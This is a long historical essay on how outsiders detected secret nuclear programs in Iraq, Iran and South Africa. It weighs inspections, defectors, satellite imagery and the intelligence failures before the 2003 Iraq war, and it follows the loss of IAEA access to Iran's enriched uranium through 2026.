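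While the inspection team was in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic separation project. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs buried near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime program then studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, which made the site's purpose much clearer. The engineer told the inspectors what to look for, but they needed the photographs and the visit to test his story.

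The second team looked for the discs, which were magnet parts. On 23 June Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp, and when they got in three days later it was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programs. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

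Iraq still denied that it had been designing a bomb. In September 1991 inspectors acting on American intelligence raided two office buildings in Baghdad and seized thousands of pages, including a progress report on an implosion weapon. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for days before letting them leave with the papers. The detection lag was about nine years, from 1982, when Iraq began exploring electromagnetic separation at Tuwaitha, to the summer of 1991. It would probably have been longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war.

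As a result, the IAEA began accepting intelligence. Its directors had previously refused to work with intelligence agencies, and it had never used its power to demand a special inspection. Baker notes that it also began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and asking for the designs of new facilities earlier, before the Additional Protocol of 1997 gave it more. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, argues in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that such powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. But Kelley reports that samples became contaminated at the agency itself and led to false accusations against Iraq.

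### How the evidence went stale

By early 1994 inspectors had removed the last weapon-usable nuclear material and destroyed the specialised equipment. Iraq had made their job harder in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying equipment and documents itself, so it could no longer prove what it had got rid of.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised the weapons programs before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. His former colleagues expected him to reveal everything, so they pre-empted him by handing over large quantities of documents they had been withholding. Outsiders learned once more that Iraq had been hiding things. Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks, but Western officials paid much less attention to that part of his account.

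Inspections stopped in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not resume for almost four years. Meanwhile, outside services had to rely on satellite images, purchase records, exiles and reports from allied services. The IAEA's inspectors later concluded that experienced CIA staff had left the subject and that their replacements were recycling old reports. According to Kelley, much of what governments gave the UN in 2002 was ten-year-old suspicions that inspectors had already resolved.

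### The claims of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials. Most of them wrote that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. No agency thought it had one yet. All of them believed it probably had chemical and biological agents.

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge rotors. The US Department of Energy, which had the government's leading enrichment experts, disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes suited artillery rockets much better, although they still believed for other reasons that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their view of the tubes and concluded only that Iraq was making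 "at least a limited effort" to acquire nuclear capabilities. Hansen cites Jeffrey Richelson, who faults senior managers in his history of nuclear intelligence for letting a majority of generalists override the nuclear specialists.

The second nuclear claim was that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The State Department's bureau called it highly dubious in the same estimate, and the CIA persuaded the White House to remove it from a presidential speech that October. President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress in January 2003 that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The IAEA received the supporting documents in February and soon found they were forged. One letter dated 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The British government maintained that it had other evidence. Even a real purchase would have meant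 little, because Iraq already had hundreds of tonnes of uranium under IAEA seal and no plant to enrich it.

The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from Curveball, an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany. He said he had worked on trucks in which Iraq produced germs for weapons. The Germans warned that they could not verify his story, and some CIA officers doubted him. According to George Tenet, then the CIA director, the agency did not fully resolve the questions about Curveball's reliability before the US government used his story.

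Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes but said that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. He described the mobile laboratories from supposed eyewitness accounts, showed drawings of the trucks and gave no hint of the doubts about Curveball. He left out the Niger claim. Ordinary listeners, and even foreign diplomats, could not check the informant and heard only a softened version of the dispute over the tubes.

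After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for the weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, had destroyed its chemical stockpile that year, except for some old remnants, and had given up its biological program by the mid-1990s. The tubes were for rockets. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad after 1991. Two trailers that the CIA had at first called germ laboratories almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story. The analysts had been more accurate about Saddam's intentions, since the group judged that he hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

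### What inspectors could establish on the ground

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that within two months they had carried out more than 350 inspections and found no banned weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, writes in his memoir *The Age of Deception* that his staff followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, he told the Security Council that the agency had no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. He said the agency needed more time to be sure about the years without inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

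The inspectors had several advantages over a distant analyst. They had a database of Iraq's sites, equipment and scientists from the 1990s. They could walk into a building that looked suspicious from above, and could see that factories had decayed under sanctions. When an intelligence service sent them to a site and they found nothing, they learned something about how reliable the service's information was. The separate UN commission for chemical, biological and missile work visited about three dozen sites that American intelligence had suggested, as part of some 700 inspections, and reported no significant finds. Its head, Hans Blix, said later that by January 2003 these results had made him and his colleagues doubtful.

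But Blix also said that until about May he and his inspectors still thought weapons might turn up. They could not be as certain as the nuclear inspectors, because a chemical or biological stockpile can fit in an ordinary warehouse, while enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment. Even nuclear inspectors can miss small amounts of material. In 2014 Iraq reported some kilograms of uranium compounds at Mosul, which the IAEA had apparently not known about when it concluded in 2012 that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material.

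### Why the services were wrong

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements in the October estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and disregard the rest. The presidential commission of 2005 also blamed old assumptions. According to Hansen, it also found that analysts had failed to tell their readers how thin the evidence was.

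In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had left out important warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the inquiries had overestimated how much better analysis would have helped. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he agreed that analysts had been far too certain and had failed to spell out or test their assumptions. But he argued that better methods would probably have led them to the same wrong answer, held with less confidence. It was reasonable to infer that Saddam was hiding something, because he had built such weapons before, had lied about them repeatedly and was putting up with ruinous sanctions that he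 could apparently have ended by telling the truth.

Saddam's own behaviour explains part of the mistake. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for most of the 1980s, to believe that he might still have the weapons. He was therefore trying to convince the UN that he had disarmed without convincing Iran. Yet in 2002 Iraq officially and flatly denied having the weapons, and this was largely true. His bluff probably mattered less than his record of lying, which had made even a true statement hard to believe. He had also misled his own side. Some of his generals were surprised to hear shortly before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, so a Western spy among them might have honestly reported that it did.

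Hansen, who had worked on American nuclear estimates, partly blames politics. He finds no sign that policymakers directly dictated the conclusions, but thinks they applied enough pressure to discourage a thorough check of the sources. The summary that senior officials read was also worded more definitely than the full estimate. Some Defense Department officials produced their own reports of close ties between Iraq and terrorists.

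Another explanation is that analysts were overcorrecting for the miss of 1991. They had just learned that a lack of evidence could mean good concealment, and Kamel's defection seemed to confirm this. Butler's inquiry saw signs of overreaction in British assessments. This account also explains why the belief was so widespread. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, and American analysts had held similar suspicions under President Clinton. Jervis emphasized this point in arguing that political pressure was not the main cause. He added that the CIA had resisted the administration's claims about Iraq and al-Qaeda, where the pressure was heaviest.

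The earlier miss therefore seems to explain the belief that Iraq had weapons better than political pressure does, though pressure seems to better explain how certain the public case sounded. Pressure also helps explain why Washington went on preparing for war in early 2003, while inspectors were visiting the suspected sites and finding nothing. This new evidence should have lowered everyone's confidence, and Blix's staff did begin to have doubts. Hansen believes that even an accurate estimate would not have changed the administration's plans.

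Many services agreed partly because their judgements were not independent. They had all drawn the same lesson from 1991 and lost access to Iraq in 1998, and several relied on the source code-named Curveball.

### The cost to later warnings

American intelligence had less credibility after Iraq, both abroad and in Congress, and its accurate warnings were doubted along with its weak ones. In August 2013 the American and British governments accused Syrian government forces, on good evidence, of killing large numbers of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged to Parliament that Iraq had "poisoned" the well of public opinion, and the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action. UN inspectors, who had been in Damascus at the time of the attack, confirmed the use of sarin less than three weeks later.

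## Iran's nuclear sites, 2002 to 2026

Iran's rivals are well placed to expose its nuclear work. American and Israeli services have spied on it for decades, with help from Britain, France and others, and an exile movement that wants to bring down the government has contacts inside the country. Because Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors have a legal basis for following up on rivals' findings. In 2002, 2009 and 2018, outsiders revealed nuclear work that Iran had hidden, and each time the IAEA later confirmed the substance of their claims. But by late 2026, after two rounds of bombing, the agency could no longer say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

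### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. The Council is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition movement that the US government then listed as a terrorist organisation. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, said that Iran was building a plant at Natanz, south of Tehran, and a heavy water plant near Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium. Jafarzadeh also named front companies that were buying equipment for the projects.

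Both sites existed, and the group was right about Arak, but it wrongly called Natanz a factory for reactor fuel. Natanz was an enrichment plant, which is a far more direct route to a bomb.

That December, about four months after the press conference, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, corrected the mistake by publishing commercial satellite images that anyone could have bought. The images showed Iran building two enormous halls below ground level. A fuel factory would not need that protection, and the institute concluded that the halls were probably for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that separate uranium isotopes.

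IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw more than a hundred centrifuges in a pilot plant designed for about a thousand. The underground halls, which had room for about 50,000 more, were still empty, and Iran had not yet enriched any uranium there.

Building the plant in secret was not clearly illegal. Under the rule that then applied to Iran, a state normally had to supply the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains. Inspectors found a violation at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop owned by one of the front companies the exiles had named. Iran refused to let them take samples there until August 2003, after it had renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with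 uranium it had secretly imported in 1991.

The IAEA traced Iran's centrifuge program back to 1985. The detection lag, measured to the public disclosure in 2002, was about 17 years for the enrichment program but only about two for the Natanz site, where construction began around 2000.

### Who told the exiles

The Council says its own network inside Iran found the sites. Others suspect that a government supplied the information. In 2006 Connie Bruck reported in the *New Yorker* that an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah said a "friendly government" had offered the information to more than one opposition group because that government did not want to be the public source. The adviser would not say whether he meant Israel. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control researcher, has argued that US intelligence was already watching Natanz and that the exiles were passing on a leak.

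The US government had probably learned something from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold Iran centrifuge designs and parts. According to Hansen, the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track Khan's dealings, and the businessman and his associates provided information that confirmed American suspicions about Iran. This supports the claim that the US government knew about the enrichment program before the exiles spoke. It is weaker evidence that the government knew about Natanz, and it is no evidence of who briefed the exiles.

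If a government did brief the exiles, it could make a secret public without admitting that it had known it. But the Council had poor credibility. In 2015 it announced that it had found another secret enrichment plant, under a Tehran suburb, and illustrated the claim with a photograph of a heavy door. Lewis and his colleagues traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. American tips had a mixed record too. In 2007 diplomats told the *Los Angeles Times* that most of the intelligence Washington had given the IAEA about Iran had proved inaccurate, and after the Iraq war few governments were inclined to accept such claims without evidence. The 2002 disclosure convinced people because satellite images and inspectors could confirm it without relying on the exiles.

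### What Iran did after 2002

The disclosure came early enough to affect Iran's nuclear program. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. In December it signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and applied it until February 2006.

That autumn Iran also halted an organised effort to design a nuclear weapon. In a National Intelligence Estimate published in part in December 2007, the American agencies attributed the halt mainly to the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's hidden nuclear work. This is good evidence that exposure can stop work on a weapon. But the United States had just invaded neighbouring Iraq, and Iran's leaders may have feared that they would be invaded too.

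Iran ended its suspension of enrichment in 2006, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, reported the country to the UN Security Council. The Council passed six resolutions on Iran's program between 2006 and 2010, most demanding that enrichment stop. Iran instead installed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz.

Arak turned out better for the countries that wanted to stop Iran. The heavy water plant opened, but the reactor meant to use its water never ran. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete.

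### Fordow

Iran built its next enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base. The IAEA later found from satellite images that workers had been digging there between 2002 and 2004 and had started again in 2006. Iran maintained that it had decided to build an enrichment plant there only in 2007.

American, British and French services had followed Fordow for several years before the public heard of it. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that one important source was Ali Reza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister who told British intelligence about the site in 2008. Iran executed him in January 2023 on charges of spying for Britain, which his family denied.

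The three governments waited because a tunnel can have many uses. American officials said afterwards they had become confident only in early 2009 that Fordow was for enrichment. If the governments had accused Iran sooner, it could have called the tunnel a shelter or storage site and kept the centrifuges out until attention moved elsewhere. The officials also said they had spent the summer preparing a detailed account of the evidence in case the secret came out.

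On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials believed that Iran had discovered that the plant was no longer secret and wanted to declare it before anyone accused it. The letter prompted them to brief the agency on 24 September. The next day President Barack Obama, President Nicolas Sarkozy and Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the finding together at a summit in Pittsburgh. Iran replied that it had declared the plant earlier than it needed to under the old 180-day rule. The IAEA said that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003 and could not drop it on its own.

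Obama argued that the plant's size was inconsistent with a peaceful program. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and each of Iran's early centrifuges could do roughly one unit a year. Fordow had room for about 3,000. A large power reactor uses around 100,000 units' worth of fuel a year, so the plant would have needed

100,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 33 years

to fuel one reactor for one year. Starting from the low-enriched uranium that Iran was already making at Natanz, a bomb would take only about 1,500 units, or half a year's work.

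When inspectors visited in October 2009, construction was well advanced but the plant had no centrifuges, so the announcement had come before it could produce anything. Recognition had taken about three years, counting from 2006, much less than for the Soviet or Iraqi programs. The announcement also helped the Western governments win over Russia and China, which in June 2010 voted for the toughest Security Council sanctions on Iran up to that point.

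Iran finished Fordow despite the exposure. It started enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent there around the end of 2011, stopped enriching there under the 2015 agreement and resumed in 2019. The main benefit of exposure was that inspectors began visiting regularly. Iran had presumably put the plant inside a mountain so that it could make bomb material in secret, and it could no longer do that.

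### The archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open safes and took tens of thousands of pages and more than a hundred discs. The files described the Amad Plan, a nuclear weapons effort that had aimed to produce five warheads before Iran halted it in 2003. Three months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the files on television. Israel also shared the material with the IAEA and several Western governments, and let selected researchers and journalists examine parts of it.

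Iran called the documents fake. European officials mostly thought they were genuine but said they changed little, since the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Netanyahu exposed the program more than fourteen years after it stopped, but the files added names, designs and places, and showed that Iran had carefully kept the knowledge.

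Eight days after the presentation, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement. He cited Israel's documents when he announced the decision, though he had threatened to withdraw for years and might well have done so without the archive. The withdrawal eventually led to less access for inspectors. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. That April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

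### What the inspectors confirmed

The archive was more useful for directing inspectors to places they could test. In September 2018 Netanyahu also told the UN General Assembly that Iran had been storing nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, a village near Tehran. An American official told Reuters that the claim was somewhat misleading because the site stored old records. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019, after Iran had removed containers, and found particles of processed uranium.

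The agency then asked to visit two sites connected with the pre-2003 work, at Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for about seven months in 2020 before allowing the visits, and samples from both sites contained man-made uranium particles. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil in 2003 and 2004, so the inspectors had to rely mostly on documents.

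These samples were better evidence against the charge of forgery than any study of the paperwork, because planting processed uranium in a building for an inspector to find two years later is much harder than forging a document about it. Iran suggested sabotage but did not persuade the IAEA. The samples could not show that any weapons work was continuing. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Turquzabad had later stored leftovers from it.

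On 12 June 2025, more than seven years after the raid, the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to explain the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to see the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day.

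### American and Israeli readings in June 2025

Israel and the United States largely agreed about how much uranium Iran had but differed over what its leaders meant to do with it. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the program he suspended in 2003. When the bombing began, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its uranium into weapons and could produce one within months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

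The two allies could disagree this much because the evidence for weapons design is so limited. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Outsiders cannot judge which government was right because Israel never published its evidence in enough detail. Trump sided with Israel and publicly said Gabbard was wrong.

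American officials could not independently verify several Israeli warnings of Iranian plots to kill Trump, according to *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Banco, 2026).

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June attacks had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). American officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

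Neither estimate established what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived.

### From inspections to satellite pictures

The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A September agreement to restart inspections had little effect, and Iran terminated it in November. Between the June war and February 2026, Iran let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to Newsday. It gave them no access to the bombed facilities.

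For those sites, the agency had to use commercial satellite images, as the private researchers had done in 2002. The images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In a February 2026 report described by the Cyprus Mail (2026), the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in that complex. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Grossi did not know the purpose of the activity at the bombed enrichment sites.

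That report came out on 27 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. The agency stopped its inspections and tracked damage to nuclear sites through satellite images and letters from Iran. By its account, the attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severely damaged the heavy water plant near Arak. Something also hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

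The bombing did not quickly produce a settlement. In June the CIA director warned Trump and other officials that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*. Trump announced a deal anyway, but by July American forces were striking Iran again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that US analysts then concluded the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By late November large-scale fighting had been paused for months, but there was no peace agreement.

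### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock therefore came to

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

bombs' worth, or perhaps nine or ten after losses in further enrichment. The IAEA told its Board in June 2026 that it could give no information about the current size, make-up or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Grossi had said in March that he believed much of the 60 percent material was still in the Isfahan tunnels.

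This material is harder to find than Natanz was. Iran needed huge halls to enrich natural uranium, but the enriched stock fits in a few dozen containers that a truck could carry. Little enrichment work remains. By the standard formula, making one bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium from the 60 percent stock takes about 60 separative work units if the leftover uranium is still about 20 percent enriched, compared with more than 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. In theory, a hundred centrifuges of the oldest type could finish the job in about seven months, in a space far smaller than Fordow. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left, because in February 2021 the agency lost access to the workshops that make them. Iran would also have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon around it.

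Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on the eve of the June war, but in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe that it is in the same tunnel complex as the uranium.

Governments can no longer compare their claims with an inspector's findings, so they have only their own intelligence. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that this makes negotiation harder because the two sides have no agreed facts. The uranium and the inspectors' lack of access were still among the main obstacles to a deal in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

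Diplomatic pressure also built slowly. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the Board chose at five meetings, starting in June 2025, not to report Iran to the Security Council, to give Iran time to cooperate. The Board reported Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against and can veto new penalties in the Council. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, expects them to support none (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors got into only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

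### New tunnels

Outsiders can still see Iran digging at new sites, the best known of which is Pickaxe Mountain, a little over a mile from Natanz. The tunnels there may be as much as 100 metres underground. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. US officials think Iran plans to shelter its nuclear program in the mountain, according to Israel National News' *US Assessment* (2026). Iran says no nuclear work is happening there and has not let inspectors in to check.

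In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security published images of another site, near Behjatabad, about halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that visible construction began in December 2025 and that a year later the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, a researcher at another American think tank, thought the tunnels looked like those of Iran's missile bases but said it was too early to tell.

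## South Africa's nuclear test site, 1977

In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon. American analysts checked the claim with their own satellites and found it was probably right. Within three weeks South Africa publicly promised not to test. This is the clearest Cold War case of one rival alerting the other to a third country's weapons program and the two then working together. South Africa never tested a nuclear weapon at the site, but it went on to build six bombs in secret.

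### From the Soviet message to the South African promise

South Africa's white minority government had few allies in 1977. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it ran a small uranium enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, that no international inspector visited.

The test site was at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert south of the Botswana border. According to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, a Soviet spy satellite found it about a week before 8 August. Workers there had drilled two 750-foot shafts for underground explosions. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa from becoming a nuclear power, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Britain, France and West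 Germany received similar messages.

On 8 August the Soviet news agency Tass published the charge. It also accused the United States, Israel and other Western countries of helping South Africa build the bomb, which made the story easier to dismiss as propaganda. A United Nations conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August, and British officials noted the timing, according to a summary of their file, *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023).

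The Americans had missed the site. In a memo to Carter that day, Acting Secretary of State Christopher (1977) wrote that the government had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. It did know that Valindaba could make enough highly enriched uranium for a small weapons program, and that scientists next door were doing experiments that might be weapons research. A document released by the National Security Archive shows that officials drafted a reply asking Brezhnev for the site's coordinates, size and layout so they could judge for themselves.

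They changed their minds within five days. American satellite photographs showed a testing tower and other structures needed for a nuclear test, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency report from later that month. In a State Department memo of 13 August, *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) judged that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility. Carter privately confirmed the finding to Brezhnev on 15 August. By 19 August the CIA saw a negligible chance that the site was anything else.

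The History News Network report suggests that the Americans already had similar images when Brezhnev wrote. If so, their analysts overlooked the site until the Soviets told them to look in the Kalahari, much as they later overlooked the pictures of Sverdlovsk until press reports prompted them to recheck the files.

The State Department first planned to demand an inspection. In a message reproduced in the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked the French foreign minister to join the demand, because the United States and France were South Africa's most important nuclear suppliers. He also suggested including Canada or the IAEA, which had no commercial interest in South Africa, so that other governments would trust the result. Farley proposed ending all American nuclear cooperation with South Africa if it refused.

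France, Britain and West Germany agreed to add their own pressure. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, so it stayed out of the talks and dealt only with Washington. The American ambassador warned the South African foreign minister that a nuclear explosion would have the "most serious consequences" for relations between their countries, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute that has published South African records. South African officials denied everything at a meeting described as stormy in the British file.

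The Americans soon gave up on an immediate inspection. On 19 August Richardson (1977), in *South African Nuclear Problem*, a White House staff memo, suggested that the South Africans were stalling, probably while they cleared the site of evidence. He also worried that they might be telling the truth and hoping to make fools of the Americans. An inspection team was ready to fly out, but the Lagos conference was three days away and officials feared that pressing too hard would make South Africa dig in. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) therefore instructed diplomats to "take South Africa's word" for the time being if it would affirm that

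- it did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them,
- the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and
- no nuclear test of any kind would take place in South Africa.

On 22 August Christopher told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that South Africa had given firm assurances. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow records the list he read out, which omitted the assurance about the Kalahari site. Dobrynin called the assurances a first step in the right direction. The next day Carter announced all three assurances, including the one about the Kalahari, at a press conference. A cable from the South African foreign ministry to its embassies, published by the Wilson Center, repeats them.

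Carter mainly wanted to prevent a test, so he did not need to believe South Africa's denial. Even a false denial would make a test more embarrassing for the country. He wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about what their plans had been if they had to, and added, "Let them save face." Pierce (2023), in *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*, also reports that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask".

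Neither power gave the public much evidence. An American draft statement of 20 August deliberately left out the intelligence on South Africa's nuclear capabilities, according to the State Department (1977) cable that contained the draft. Anonymous officials later described the satellite pictures to reporters, but readers could not examine the pictures themselves. They could see that Washington took a Soviet accusation seriously, even though it had good reason to reject a story that blamed the West. Agreement between two adversaries is better evidence than either one's word, provided that each has checked the facts for itself.

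### The bombs that followed

American officials did not expect that South Africa's promise would end the program. On 22 August Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, sent Carter an intelligence assessment that South Africa would not give up its long-standing effort to build a bomb under any foreseeable circumstances. The analysts also thought no credible Western threat would prevent a test once South Africa's leaders had decided on one. Three days later Brzezinski reported the State Department's view that South Africa would probably drop or postpone the test but keep the program. The department thought South Africa could stockpile bombs secretly and nobody could prove its assurances false. It also thought the publicity over the site might help South Africa nearly as much as a test, since other countries would now suspect it had the bomb.

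The intelligence assessment was right about the weapons but overestimated how soon South Africa could set one off, assuming it could do so within weeks. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, has explained that the event planned for August 1977 was a "cold" test, a rehearsal of the device and its instruments without the highly enriched uranium core. The Valindaba plant had not yet made enough of that uranium for a real test. So the Soviet warning came, and pressure closed the site, before South Africa had a working bomb to test.

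Losing the site mattered less because South Africa chose a simple design. Its bombs worked like a gun, firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The United States had dropped a bomb of this type on Hiroshima without testing it first. The loss would have been much more serious for a country that needed to test a more complicated design.

The two powers continued to exchange information. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow of March 1978, the Soviet government wrote that South Africa was still developing weapons, was equipping one test site and building another, and had begun work on a reactor for making plutonium. It proposed acting through the UN Security Council. The Americans replied that they had seen some activity in the Kalahari but no second site and no such reactor, and that they had no grounds to conclude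 that South Africa was breaking its word. They did not want to go to the Council while they were trying to negotiate safeguards for Valindaba.

Moscow was right that weapons work was continuing, but it seems to have been wrong about the reactor, since South Africa's bombs used enriched uranium. Eight months after the discovery, American intelligence analysts wrote in a memorandum released as the National Security Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were doing.

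In direct talks in 1978, a South African general told an American delegation that the Kalahari site was for secret, non-nuclear military work, according to the *Memorandum From the Ambassador at Large (Smith)*. American experts could explain some of the features in their pictures only as preparations for nuclear testing, and the diplomats asked for another meeting to discuss them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in South Africa to the Department of State* describes the reply as friendly but inconclusive.

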